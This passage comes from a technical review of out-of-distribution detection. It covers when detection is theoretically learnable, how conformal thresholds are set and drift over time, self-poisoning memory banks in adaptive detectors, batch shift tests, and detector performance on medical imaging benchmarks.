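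Fang and colleagues prove that when the list of ID distributions is finite and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable if and only if compatibility holds. To prove the "if" half, they construct a method that stores a good rule for each listed distribution, finds the distribution closest to the training sample, and uses its rule. The chance of picking the wrong distribution shrinks as the sample size n grows, and the excess risk falls almost as fast as 1/√n.

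The claim that detection is learnable only if compatibility holds seems to need an extra assumption when there are infinitely many OOD distributions. Suppose there are infinitely many possible foreign inputs, and each rule misses exactly one of them, a different one for each rule. No rule detects all of them, so compatibility fails. But a method could use the randomness in its training sample to choose at random among more and more rules as the sample grows, and its chance of missing any particular foreign input would then tend to zero.

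Fang and colleagues argue that a finite list is realistic because researchers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This seems too optimistic. The method in the proof needs the list in advance, along with a rule that already works for each entry. It uses the training data only to identify which entry applies, so all knowledge about out-of-distribution inputs has to come from another source.

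Detection can also be learned for infinitely many ID distributions if three conditions hold. First, the density of an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs, measured relative to a fixed reference distribution, must lie between 1/b and b wherever the reference has support, so that no region is too rare or too concentrated. Second, for each domain, some hypothesis must make no errors. Third, the hypothesis space must have a finite Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to multiple classes. Among the rules that make no mistakes on the training sample, the learning method picks the one that flags the most reference points as OOD.

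For example, let b = 2 and let the reference spread evenly over a region of volume 1. The ID density is then at least 1 on the ID support, so if a rule wrongly flags 1% of the ID data, the region it wrongly flags has volume at most 0.01. The chosen rule accepts no more total volume than the perfect rule, so the region it wrongly accepts also has volume at most 0.01. The OOD density is at most 4, so the rule misses at most 4% of the OOD data. The assumption excludes OOD data concentrated at a single point, the case in which every method fails in the impossibility proof. For photographs, though, the assumption requires a reference distribution that covers everything the detector might receive.

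### Accepting only what cannot be foreign

Garov and Chaudhuri start from a cautious learner. It considers every domain that could have produced the training sample and accepts an input only if it lies outside the OOD support of each one. Because the true domain is among them, the learner never accepts an OOD input. It works if it eventually accepts nearly all ID data. Whether it does depends on how many domains the assumptions exclude.

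If we assume only that the supports are separate, any unseen input might be out-of-distribution, so the learner can accept only the training samples. The table shows what a learner can achieve under additional assumptions. Every result in it assumes that the supports are separate and that any constants in the assumptions are known in advance.

| Additional assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
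|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| OOD inputs are more than τ from the ID support | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a bounded diameter |
| The ID density or the OOD density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a bounded diameter |
| The ID support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The ID support is convex and the ID data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

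When in-distribution and OOD inputs have separate supports, a perfect rule exists, so a method that can bring the total risk towards zero also brings both error rates towards zero. This holds regardless of α, the share of OOD inputs.

### A gap of known size

If every OOD input is more than τ away from the ID support, a detector can safely accept every input within τ of a training sample. For example, if the ID data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, ten bins of width 0.1 cover the interval. If each bin contains a training sample, every point in the interval is within 0.1 of a sample, so the detector accepts all ID inputs and no OOD ones.

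With 100 samples, the chance that a particular bin stays empty is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. The chance that at least one of the ten bins stays empty is at most ten times as large, which is below 0.0003, so the detector is perfect with probability above 99.97%.

The ID data don't have to spread evenly. With M bins, the method can afford to leave a bin empty if its probability is below ε/M, because all such bins together contain less than ε of the ID data. Garov and Chaudhuri show that

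N = (M/ε) · log(M/ε)

samples keep the false-alarm rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For ten bins and ε = 0.05, that is about 1,060 samples, whatever the distribution within the interval.

### What happens in many dimensions

In d dimensions the bins are cubes with sides of at most τ/√d, so that their diagonals are no longer than τ. With a gap of τ = 0.1, covering a unit square takes 15 × 15 = 225 bins, and covering a unit cube in ten dimensions takes 32^10, or about 10^15.

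The count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, since each sample makes a ball acceptable rather than one small cube. But in ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 fills less than three ten-billionths of the unit cube. If the ID data spread evenly over the cube, the detector needs about two billion samples before it can accept half of the ID data.

Images have far more dimensions, but the distances between them are also larger. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, so five bins per pixel value are enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which gives 5^3072 bins, or about 10^2147.

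Most of those bins contain only noise, and real images occupy a much smaller region. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet images vary in only 26 to 43 independent directions, although each has 150,528 pixel values. The required number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of directions. Dividing each of 26 directions into ten bins gives 10^26 bins, but ImageNet has only about a million training images. The estimate is also uncertain, since a different method in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives 97 directions even for the simple handwritten digits of MNIST.

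Devroye and Wise's shrinking radius has the same problem. With a million samples, n^(−1/d) is 0.001 in two dimensions but 0.59 in 26. A guarantee based on pixel distances is therefore very weak for images, even if the gap exists.

### Smooth densities

A smoothness assumption can replace the gap. A density f is Hölder continuous if, for some constants C and γ,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

With γ = 1, this just limits how steep the density can be. The ID and OOD supports may now be arbitrarily close, but at least one density must fall gradually to zero near the border.

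If the OOD density is smooth and is zero on the ID support, it is also small near that support. A detector can therefore divide the input space into bins and accept every bin that contains a training sample. Suppose the input space is an interval of length 1 and the OOD density changes by at most d over any distance d. In a bin of width 0.1 that touches the ID support, the OOD density is then at most 0.1, so the accepted bins contain at most 10% of the OOD data. Bins of width 0.01 reduce this limit to 1%, but the detector needs more training samples to cover the ID support.

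If the ID density is smooth instead, it is low near any point where OOD data can occur, so the method accepts only bins with many training samples and flags the rest. The first learner resembles a nearest-neighbour detector, and the second a likelihood detector.

Of the assumptions in the table, smoothness looks the most promising for near-OOD data, because it requires no gap. But the method requires values for C and γ, which nobody knows for photographs. If images lie close to a thin, low-dimensional region of pixel space, the density rises very steeply at the region's edge, and C may be so large that the guarantee is useless. The constants also depend on the choice of coordinates, as the density does. The number of bins still grows very rapidly with the dimension.

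### Convex supports

If the ID support is convex, the method can safely accept the convex hull of the training samples, because the smallest convex region containing them all must lie inside the support. On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest sample to the largest. A new ID input falls outside it only if it is smaller than all n samples or larger than all of them, which happens with probability at most 2/(n + 1). With 99 samples, the average false-alarm rate is at most 2%.

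In two dimensions, a detector that flags every point outside the convex hull of its training sample can fail completely. Suppose 99% of the ID data lie on the rim of a disc and 1% lie inside. The hull of any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points, so the detector flags almost all the ID data on the rim as OOD. No other method can solve the problem, because the OOD data might lie in a thin sliver between two neighbouring sampled points.

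This case can't occur if the ID data has a density, because the rim has no area and therefore no probability. With enough samples, the hull then covers nearly all the ID data. But most of the data can still lie in tiny discs around the corners of a polygon with very many sides, and the method can't determine whether a corner missing from the sample is ID or OOD. No fixed sample size is enough for every such polygon, so detection isn't uniformly learnable even when the support is bounded.

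Garov and Chaudhuri also give conditions under which detection is uniformly learnable for a very restricted family of ID supports. For instance, suppose the ID support always runs from 0 to some unknown t of at least 1. A detector that accepts everything from 0 up to the largest training sample never accepts a point outside the support, and with 60 samples its false-alarm rate is below 5% with a probability of 95%.

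Convexity is a poor assumption for photographs, because the average of two pictures of dogs is a double exposure, which a camera pointed at a dog would not normally produce. The assumption is more plausible for the features of a single class. Applying it to all classes together would be risky, because their convex hull includes the space between classes, where out-of-distribution inputs may well fall.

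### Far-OOD data, near-OOD data and learned features

The assumption of a fixed gap between ID and OOD data fits far-OOD data best, and Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection by it. They note that under this assumption the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible risk, if the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable. This gives some theoretical support to the finding that most detectors do better on far-OOD data. But test sets labelled far-OOD don't always have a gap. For example, the same igloo photograph appears in both Places and ImageNet, so the distance between those two datasets is zero.

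Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that images of different classes in one dataset were rarely very close, which is mildly encouraging for near-OOD detection. The exceptions included a few identical images with different labels, and *OCCAM* (2024) found eight such duplicates among 40,000 ImageNet images. A finite sample is also weak evidence of how far apart the supports are, since they may be much closer than any two sampled images of different classes. And a gap between cats and dogs isn't enough, because the detector can accept a new cat only if it is close to a cat in the training set.

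Learned features make that second requirement easier to meet, since training pulls images of the same class together. *OCCAM* reports that the classes of Tiny ImageNet are well separated in several feature spaces, but this doesn't guarantee a gap between those classes and the inputs a detector meets later. For example, a network that measures only height gives a shed the same features as a truck of equal height. The two supports then overlap in feature space even if they are far apart in pixel space, and none of the results in the table apply.

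Information about the test inputs can replace some of these assumptions. Fang and colleagues point to earlier guarantees for methods that use unlabelled test data during training. *Medix* (2025) bounds the share of OOD inputs that an idealised filter would leave in unlabelled data collected during deployment. But unlabelled data can be ambiguous. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs two situations, one with harmless drift in the ID data and one with outliers that resemble rare ID inputs. The unlabelled inputs have the same distribution in both situations, so no method that uses only those inputs can respond correctly to both.

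## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

Every detector needs a score threshold for raising an alarm. Ideally, the threshold would balance false alarms against misses, but *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that this requires OOD data. ID data alone are enough to set a threshold that gives a tolerable false-alarm rate.

The usual procedure starts with ID inputs that were not used to train the network or fit the detector. The team computes their scores, picks a false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the matching quantile. With 1,000 held-out images and a rate of 5%, the threshold is at about the 50th-highest score.

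This leaves the miss rate uncontrolled. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) cites OpenOOD results in which CIFAR-10 detectors set to accept 95% of ID images also accepted 32% to 91% of OOD images.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. It has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches half of the OOD inputs.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
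| OOD | 100 | 50 |
| ID | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 545 |

Suppose a detector catches half of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it raises 50 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is right. A better score that caught all 100 OOD inputs at the same false alarm rate would raise this only to about one in six. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, the original detector would raise 500 true alarms and 450 false ones.

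### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares a new input's score with those of n held-out ID inputs, the calibration set:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, p is 20/1,000, or 2%. The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate.

The guarantee requires the new ID input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so p falls at or below α with probability at most α. This holds for any network and any score, as long as the team fixes both before looking at the calibration data.

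This condition does not guarantee that the detector will catch OOD inputs. A detector that assigned random scores would also satisfy it, and at α = 5% would catch about 5% of OOD inputs. A p-value of 2% also does not mean that the input has a 2% chance of being ID. In the example above, most inputs with p-values below 5% are ID.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a team usually has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses a known result to describe how the actual false-alarm rate varies between sets. For continuous scores, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, it falls between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. The relative error depends on nα, so a 1% target needs five times as many images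 for the same relative accuracy.

Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Because the p-values are larger, the detector catches fewer OOD inputs.

To limit the share of false alarms among all alarms to a tolerated level α, a team can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a batch of m inputs. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that it works for conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration data.

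In the example with 10,000 inputs, flagging 50 with a target of 10% requires the 50th-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0005. About five ID inputs would have p-values that low, which is 10% of 50. But with n calibration images, p can never be below 1/(n + 1), so the team needs at least 1,999 of them, and the OOD inputs have to score higher than nearly all of them. For near-OOD data, the procedure may flag nothing. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) notes that versions for inputs that arrive one at a time are more conservative in practice.

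### Outliers in the calibration set

A calibration set may contain a few unnoticed OOD inputs. These usually have high scores and raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect for a nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10 with six OOD datasets. The target false-alarm rate was 1%, and 5% of the calibration images were OOD.

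| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | OOD images caught, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Top 5% of scores removed | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 highest-scoring images labelled, outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All outliers removed | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Removing the highest-scoring images without labels also removes unusual in-distribution images, so the threshold falls too far. Labeling fifty images recovered most of the lost detection without exceeding the target false-alarm rate.

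### When the ID data change

A new camera or scanner can raise the scores of ordinary inputs. Those inputs are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, and the old threshold produces too many false alarms.

Reweighting the calibration scores can correct for a known change in the mix of inputs. Suppose night photographs make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of the ID inputs after deployment. Each night score then gets a weight of 5 and each daytime score a weight of 0.56. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that reweighting can't help with kinds of input missing from the calibration set. If a team estimates the weights from unlabelled traffic, OOD inputs can also distort them.

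*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured the effect of an outdated threshold in 96 combinations of network and dataset. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, thresholds set on training data produced false alarms on 19.4% of ID test inputs, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on held-out test inputs. Much of this gap may come from the ordinary difference between training data and new data, so it is a weak guide to how fast thresholds become outdated in use.

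Continually recalculating the threshold from recent traffic can make a detector miss inputs it should flag. Suppose a detector always flags the top 5% of recent scores. If OOD inputs rise to 20% of the traffic and all score higher than the ID inputs, the detector catches only a quarter of them.

### How a memory bank fills with the wrong examples

Some adaptive detectors keep a bank of presumed OOD examples and give higher OOD scores to inputs that resemble them. They add a fixed fraction of every batch to the bank, choosing the inputs with the highest scores. When a batch contains no OOD inputs, they add only ID inputs. Similar ID inputs then get higher OOD scores, which makes further wrong additions more likely.

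The theory in *Self-Poisoning* tracks ρ, the share of the bank that is wrong. If q(ρ) is the expected share of wrong additions, each update changes ρ on average by

(number added / new bank size) · (q(ρ) − ρ)

The bank therefore gets worse whenever its new additions are worse than its current contents. In the experiments, q was approximately a + bρ, where a is the share of wrong additions to a clean bank and b measures the feedback. If b is below 1, ρ settles at a/(1 − b) or 1, whichever is smaller. If b is 1 or more and a is positive, the bank ends up entirely wrong.

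The last column below applies this formula to the paper's measured values of a and b.

| OOD share of traffic | a | b | Wrong share of bank in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The bank performs worst when OOD inputs are rare, and feedback explains little of that failure. A detector that must add a fixed fraction of every batch to the bank will add mostly ID inputs when the batch contains almost no OOD inputs. When OOD inputs made up at most 10% of the traffic and arrived in bursts, AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 points, and by 11.4 points in a repeat with new random seeds.

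The paper's remedy is to judge additions to the bank only against a fixed set of ID inputs. In the main tests, at most 11.1% of the bank's entries were then wrong. But at the same false-alarm rate, the detector did no better with the protected bank than without it, so on these features a team could leave the bank out.

### Two situations with the same unlabelled data

Fixing the bank doesn't solve the threshold problem, because harmless drift and contamination can still look the same in unlabelled data. The paper's proof also shows how many OOD inputs this costs a detector. Suppose 10% of ID inputs used to score above the threshold τ, and the team tolerates a false-alarm rate of 10%. Consider two possible changes:

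- **Contamination:** the ID inputs stay the same, but 10% of the traffic is now OOD. The OOD scores all lie above τ and are distributed exactly like the ID scores above τ.
- **Harmless drift:** all the traffic is still ID, but high scores have become more common, by exactly the amount that gives the same overall distribution of scores.

In both cases, 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19% of the traffic scores above τ. Under harmless drift, all of these are false alarms, so a valid rule has to raise the threshold until it flags only 10% of the traffic. A rule that uses only unlabelled scores must then do the same under contamination, where it catches only 10/19, or 53%, of the OOD inputs. The old threshold would have caught all of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

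In general, if π is the OOD share under contamination, the rule can catch at most

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

For α = 10%, this limit is 92% when π is 1% and 69% when π is 5%. It applies to the worst case, in which OOD scores look exactly like high ID scores. A rule that used the images themselves might still distinguish the two situations, unless the images also had the same distribution in both.

A cautious rule can at least limit false alarms. If a team is sure that at most 20% of its traffic is OOD, it can flag the 8% of inputs that score as most likely OOD. At least 80% of the traffic is ID, so even if every flagged input is ID, the false-alarm rate is at most 8/80, or 10%. The paper's version estimates the OOD share from the scores and adds a safety margin. In 1,695 tests with outdated thresholds, its false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded the 10% target. In the median test,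 it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with labels. The estimate depends on an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm, so it is safer to use a maximum the team is sure of.

### What a few labels add

Labeling some inputs can quickly distinguish the two situations. Under contamination, 10 of every 19 inputs above the old threshold are OOD. If a reviewer labels ten of them at random, the chance of finding no OOD input is (9/19)^10, or about 0.06%. If OOD inputs make up 1% of all inputs instead of 10%, the reviewer needs about 50 labels to bring that chance below 1%.

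Controlling the miss rate is far more demanding. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024), experts label every flagged input and a random fraction of the accepted ones. (The title's "false positives" are called misses here.) The random fraction is needed because misses occur only among accepted inputs. Suppose the experts find 90 OOD inputs among the flagged ones and two more in a random fifth of the accepted ones. Each of the two counts five times, so the detector missed an estimated 10 of 100 OOD inputs.

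The method then picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin below a limit such as 5%. Until a threshold meets that limit, experts review every input. The margin in the proof can fall below five percentage points only after experts have labelled more than 6,000 OOD inputs. If 1% of the traffic is OOD, they must first review over 600,000 inputs. The proof also assumes that the OOD data don't change. Yamada and colleagues extend the method by retraining the score on the labelled inputs, but their guarantee has the same limitation.

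### Testing a batch instead of an input

A team may want to know whether its traffic as a whole has changed, not which inputs are OOD. Small signals from individual inputs add up over a batch. If 3% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches half of them, it raises about 635 alarms instead of the usual 500. The number of false alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 22, so an increase of 135 looks decisive.

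But this calculation treats the false-alarm rate as known. With 1,000 calibration images, the uncertainty in that rate adds a standard deviation of about 69 alarms, so 635 alarms is less than two standard deviations above the expected number. Bates and colleagues proved that Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, fails for this reason. For large samples, when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. They also give a corrected version.

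Batch tests can detect changes that no single input reveals, such as a rise in the share of dogs from 50% to 90%. In Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton's *Failing Loudly* (2018), the most successful approach was to reduce each input to the outputs of a pretrained classifier and then compare the two samples statistically. Larger batches make smaller changes detectable. In the test that Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) propose in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the threshold shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the batch size. A very large batch can therefore trigger an alarm over a change too small to affect the classifier's accuracy. But batch tests are very unlikely to detect one foreign input among 10,000 familiar ones.

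Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days. Test martingales limit this risk by measuring evidence of change as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on how new scores will rank against reference scores. If nothing has changed, no bet is profitable on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%.

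The standard version compares each score with all earlier ones, so inputs that arrive after a change gradually make later inputs look normal. Using a fixed set of reference scores prevents this, but the set describes the ID scores only approximately, and a gambler could profit from its errors even without a change. One solution is to charge a small penalty on every bet. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probability of each new rank from the earlier ranks.

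With the penalty, a gambler who bets through a long quiet period loses wealth and reacts slowly when a change comes. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin at different times, so that some of it is still intact when the change comes. They tested this on a stream of 8,000 clean ImageNet images followed by heavily corrupted ones, scoring each image by the entropy of a classifier's predictions. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay before the alarm was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method with a fixed reference set.

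The alarm shows only that the scores have changed. Someone still has to label a sample of the new inputs before deciding whether to recalibrate the detector or reject them.

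## Detection in deployed medical imaging systems

*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes two common failures in hospital imaging systems. The image archive may send a scan of another body part to software for the lungs, or a chest scan may show a blood clot or inflammation that looks like a tumour.

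An alarm helps only if the hospital knows what to do next, and that depends on why the image is foreign.

| Foreign input | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong image type or body part | A chest X-ray sent to a retina classifier | Reject |
| Poor acquisition | A blurred retinal photograph | Reject and retake, or defer to a clinician |
| New scanner or protocol | CT slices thinner than any in training | Defer until a local test, then carry on if it goes well |
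| New patient group | More patients from a group that was rare in training | Carry on, and measure accuracy for that group |
| Unseen disease | A rare cancer sent to a classifier for two common ones | Defer to a clinician |

Rejecting a chest X-ray sent to a retinal classifier loses nothing, because no answer about the retina could be right. An image of a disease absent from the training data is still usable, and a clinician may recognise the disease when the classifier can't. Images from a new scanner all differ from the training data in the same way, so it makes more sense to make one decision about the scanner than thousands about individual images. Rejecting images from patients whose group was rare in the training data would deny those patients the service, and their images may not look unusual anyway.

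Whether a shift changes the correct label is a poor guide to how a system should respond. *OpenMIBOOD* includes a classifier that uses brain MRI to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. A CT scan of the same person has the same correct label, but CT shows the loss of brain tissue less clearly, so the benchmark treats CT scans as near-OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* also tests whether detectors catch covariate shift, because medical training sets are often small and a hospital can't assume its model will work on images from a new scanner.

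### Screening out the wrong kind of image

Images of entirely the wrong kind are the easiest to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, compares two ways to separate ordinary colour photographs of the retina from other images, including brain MRIs, chest X-rays, skin photographs and special types of retinal scan. The simple method computes 39 hand-designed features, such as how circular the bright region is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to 100 decision trees. The deep method is a ResNet-18. Both methods learn from examples of the retinal photographs and the other images.

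On 61,143 images, both methods had an AUROC of 1.000 at every resolution. On the external test set, the simple method's accuracy was between 98.5% and 99.9%, and the network's was between 99.5% and 100%. A rule that rejected every image would already have been 96% accurate on this set, because 14,637 of its 15,234 images were not retinal photographs. The paper also lists the skin photographs and one endoscopy collection under both the training data and the external data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods detect kinds of images that were missing from training.

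At the lowest resolution, the simple method took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183. Loading accounted for 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds, and a server that keeps the network in memory would avoid most of that time. Without loading, the network took 10 milliseconds and the simple method took 16. A person can inspect the simple method's features, which is a better argument for it than speed.

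### Leading detectors on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* tests whether detectors that do well on natural photographs also do well on harder medical cases. It applies 24 post-hoc detectors to three classifiers:

- **Tissue slides:** the classifier recognises dividing cells in small crops. The near-OOD crops come from other types of cancer, mostly with other scanners or stains as well.
- **Surgery:** the classifier recognises ten instruments in videos of gallbladder operations at one hospital. The near-OOD videos show different instruments.
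- **Brain MRI:** this is the Alzheimer's classifier. The near-OOD scans show strokes or brain tumours, or are CT scans.

The table gives AUROCs on near-OOD data, with the average FPR@95 in the last column.

| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several weighted layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 12.0% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 48.8% |
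| Mahalanobis, final features | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 62.6% |
| SCALE | 55.7% | 39.0% | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 80.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 91.7% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 92.3% |

ASH and SCALE, two of the strongest detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50, perform close to chance on the tissue slides and worse than chance on the surgical videos. Detectors that use feature distances generally do better than those that use logits. *OpenMIBOOD* suggests this is because medical images vary less and medical classifiers have fewer classes, which may make the features more compact, but it leaves the question open.

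In the surgical videos, the logits were misleading. The classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to images from robotic kidney operations on pigs. The features of these unfamiliar instruments were mostly close to those of graspers, and the classifier seemed to use that label for anything that didn't clearly belong to another class. On these images, the detectors based on logits or probabilities had an average AUROC of 34%.

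The layered Mahalanobis detector performed best, but it learned its layer weights from held-out images of the same out-of-distribution datasets used for testing, which a hospital wouldn't have. It also seems to detect mainly changes in appearance. On the tissue slides, it almost perfectly separated the familiar crops from those of a different cancer type in another species, imaged with a different scanner. It did much worse on a human cancer type from the same hospital and scanner, where the main difference was the disease itself.

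A detector can do well without being tuned on out-of-distribution images. PRISM, the multi-layer method of Krumpl and colleagues, averaged AUROCs of 92.0% on the tissue slides, 92.6% on the surgical videos and nearly 100% on the brain scans. Mahalanobis++ averaged 80.7%, 71.7% and 99.9%. These averages also cover far-OOD and extreme data, so they aren't comparable with the table. Success on one medical task doesn't guarantee success on another. GRAM, for example, reached 99.4% on the brain scans but only 36.5% on the surgical videos.

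Some misses may be harmless. In the surgical benchmark, most detectors failed to flag frames with moderate smoke, and even the layered Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 65% on the smoky frames. The smoke was often in parts of the image without an instrument, so encoding it would have done little to help the classifier. A model that recognises organs might need to flag the same frames.

### Unseen diseases

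Missing an unseen disease is more serious, because the classifier then gives the patient a wrong diagnosis. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, held out some classes from each of six medical datasets and used them as near-OOD data. Their detector uses a diffusion model, but doesn't reconstruct the image. It moves the image five steps towards pure noise and records the model's noise estimate ε_t at each step. The score combines the estimates with their rates of change, Δε_t:

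s(x) = ‖ε_1 + … + ε_5‖³ + ‖Δε_1 + … + Δε_5‖³

The method then fits a density to the scores of familiar images and flags an input whose score is improbable under that density. It can therefore flag inputs with unusually low scores as well as those with unusually high ones.

| Familiar data | AUROC, held-out classes | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89.6% | 95.6% |
| Skin lesions | 77.3% | 99.1% |
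| Colon tissue | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Kidney cells | 64.6% | 99.9% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 86.8% | 100% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 89.3% | 70.7% |

The skin result is the most relevant to a dermatology system that encounters a condition absent from its training data. It was the best score among the methods compared, but only slightly above the 75.5% of an earlier energy-based model. The images were only 128 pixels wide, so the test doesn't measure how well a detector could perform with the detail in a clinical photograph.

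The detector used one diffusion model for all the colour datasets and another for all the greyscale ones. For blood cells, the model trained on colon tissue scored 89.6%, slightly better than one trained on blood cells (88.6%) and much better than one trained on ImageNet (59.7%). The detector took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a detector that reconstructs the image.

In pathology, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, used a model pretrained to match slides with text. Their method, ZIO, resembles MCM but adds a picture to each class name:

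1. Average the text vectors of several phrases that name a known disease.
2. Compute the image vector of one example slide of that disease.
3. Average the two vectors and rescale the result to length 1. This is the prototype w_c of class c.
4. For a new slide with normalised vector v, use the similarity to the closest prototype, with the sign reversed, as the score.

S(x) = −max_c ⟨v, w_c⟩

The known diseases were the two most common types of lung cancer. On breast, colon and pancreatic cancers, ZIO had AUROCs between 95% and 99% and FPR@95 between 6% and 27%. On average, it outperformed 40 other detectors that used the same image features.

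Lung tissue was a more realistic test, because a lung classifier is more likely to receive a rare lung cancer than a colon cancer. ZIO had an AUROC of about 97% on tissue with non-malignant conditions such as inflammation and fibrosis, but only 87% on rare lung cancers. Among the other leading methods that Kahya and colleagues tested on the rare cancers, the Mahalanobis detector did best, at 80%.

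These tests used familiar and foreign slides from different collections, so differences in preparation may have made the foreign slides easier to detect. A version of ZIO that works on small patches of a slide shows some sign of this. Its AUROC on colon cancer was 81% when the colon slides came from the same source as the lung slides, and 92% and 96% when they came from two other sources. The whole-slide version showed no such pattern.

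### Outlines that look right

A segmentation model outlines a tumour or organ, and doctors may use the outline to plan radiotherapy or measure growth. If a scan contains no lung tumour, a lung tumour model should mark nothing, but it may draw an outline anyway. This error can be harder for a clinician to question than a classifier's single wrong label, because the false outline can have a plausible shape and location, with no sign that the scan was out-of-distribution.

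Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained a model to outline lung tumours and tested it on 2,232 CT scans. It outlined at least one tumour on about 90% of scans from patients with a blood clot in the lung and on about two-thirds of abdominal scans, including scans of healthy people. It outlined nothing on fewer than 3 of 98 lung-cancer scans, so a blank result is a useful warning that a scan is out-of-distribution, but most out-of-distribution scans don't produce one.

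Averaging the softmax probabilities over the outline gives a simple detector, but it inherits the model's false confidence. RF-Deep, the method Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan propose, looks at the features around the outline instead:

1. Cut four cubes, each 12.8 centimetres wide, around the predicted tumours.
2. Average the segmentation model's activations in each cube at five depths, which gives a vector of 1,488 numbers.
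3. Pass each vector to a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, to estimate the probability that the scan is foreign.
4. Average the estimates for the four cubes.

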